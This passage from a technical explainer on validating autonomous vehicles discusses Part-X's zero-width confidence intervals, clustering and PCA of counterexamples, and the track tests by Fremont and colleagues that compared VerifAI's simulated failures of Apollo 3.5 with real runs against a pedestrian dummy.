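The second-gear result (AT52) can't be literally true, because Part-X found a violation after 66.5 simulations on average, which would be next to impossible if violations had no volume. The boxes may have been too coarse. With 2,000 simulations and about 40 for each new box, Part-X can examine only about 50 boxes, which on average are larger than the whole violating region. So no box is likely to consist entirely of counterexamples, and a surrogate fitted to mostly safe runs may predict safety almost everywhere. Rounding doesn't explain the result, because the same table includes an upper bound as small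 as 0.0027%.

That would explain an estimate of zero but not an interval of zero width. The 2021 paper calculates the interval from the spread of the estimates across repeated searches. If the competition's intervals are calculated the same way, ten searches that all return zero produce an interval from zero to zero. The interval then measures how well the searches agree, and they can all be wrong in the same way.

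Part-X also gave an interval of zero to zero for the F-16 and for the nested rule on the last gap between the cars. It found no violations in either case, but other tools did, so it would have been wrong to take these intervals as evidence of safety.

The high estimates may come from uncertain regions. If the chosen quantile is low, every point where a violation is merely possible counts towards the volume. On one synthetic function in the 2021 paper, counting undecided boxes as violating gave a volume of 32, when the true value was about 17.

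### How many different failures?

A set of 100 counterexamples may all be instances of the same failure, and testers usually check for this by clustering them. The k-means algorithm, for example, places $k$ centres among the counterexamples, assigns each counterexample to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The tester has to rescale the parameters first, or a distance in metres will outweigh a reaction time in seconds.

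The number of clusters alone can flatter a search. If a share $q_i$ of the counterexamples falls in cluster $i$, a better measure is the effective number of clusters,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}.$$

A set of 100 counterexamples scores 5 if it divides into five clusters of 20, but only 1.08 if one cluster contains 96 and four others contain one each. On such a measure, a bandit sampler that finds slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy could still score higher.

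Clusters in the parameter space needn't match causes. In the earlier example of two cars at a junction, k-means would split the diagonal strip of collisions into several clusters, even though they share one cause. Principal component analysis, which VerifAI also offers, finds the directions in which the counterexamples vary most. For the four elites from that strip, one direction accounts for 99% of the variance, and both arrival times increase together along it. This points to the real cause, the small difference between the arrival times.

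*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes learning the whole distribution of failures, because a system can fail in several unrelated ways that a search for individual counterexamples may not capture. Its model generates failures for any given starting situation and was tested on a four-way intersection with one other vehicle.

### Do simulated failures happen on a real track?

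In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested counterexamples from VerifAI on a track in California. The vehicle was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that detects obstacles with neural networks. The team built a detailed copy of the track in the LGSVL driving simulator. In the scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The three parameters that varied were when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

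About 2% of 1,294 simulations violated the requirement. The team chose two of these scenarios, three safe ones close to failures, and two safe ones surrounded by other safe runs. They then ran each several times on the track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Outcome in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
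| Safe, among other safe runs | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation clearly helped to pick dangerous tests. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided less than 1% of the time. But there were too few runs to estimate the rates precisely. One violation in 15 runs of the safe scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 28%. Both failing scenarios came from one cluster, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce the other failures.

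The team could list several possible reasons why three of the eight runs turned out safe, but could not tell which applied. The dummy's motor had no suitable automatic trigger, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. The car's starting position depended on GPS, the simulated laser scanner returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different hardware. Even across five track runs of the same safe scenario, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

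To separate these causes, Fremont and colleagues measured the pedestrian's actual movements in four track runs and simulated each run five times. The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point, partly because the simulated car turned more sharply. The five simulations of each run also differed from one another, by 1 to 4 on the same scale. Because the simulator is deterministic, this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The team concluded that the simulation was too inaccurate to support guarantees about the real car. The same limitation applies to a confidence bound calculated from simulated runs.

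The recordings also showed that Apollo can fail in different ways in the same scenario. In the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run of the same scenario, it detected the pedestrian but kept switching between yielding and overtaking. Clustering by scenario parameters would have grouped these two failures together. This switching caused four of the six violations on the track, and a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path caused the remaining one.

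Track tests take a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one and another half day for about 25 runs. Fremont and colleagues suggest repeating each simulation beforehand, because scenarios with consistent results are more likely to turn out the same way on the track. Large variation between repeats may also be a sign that the driving software is too sensitive.
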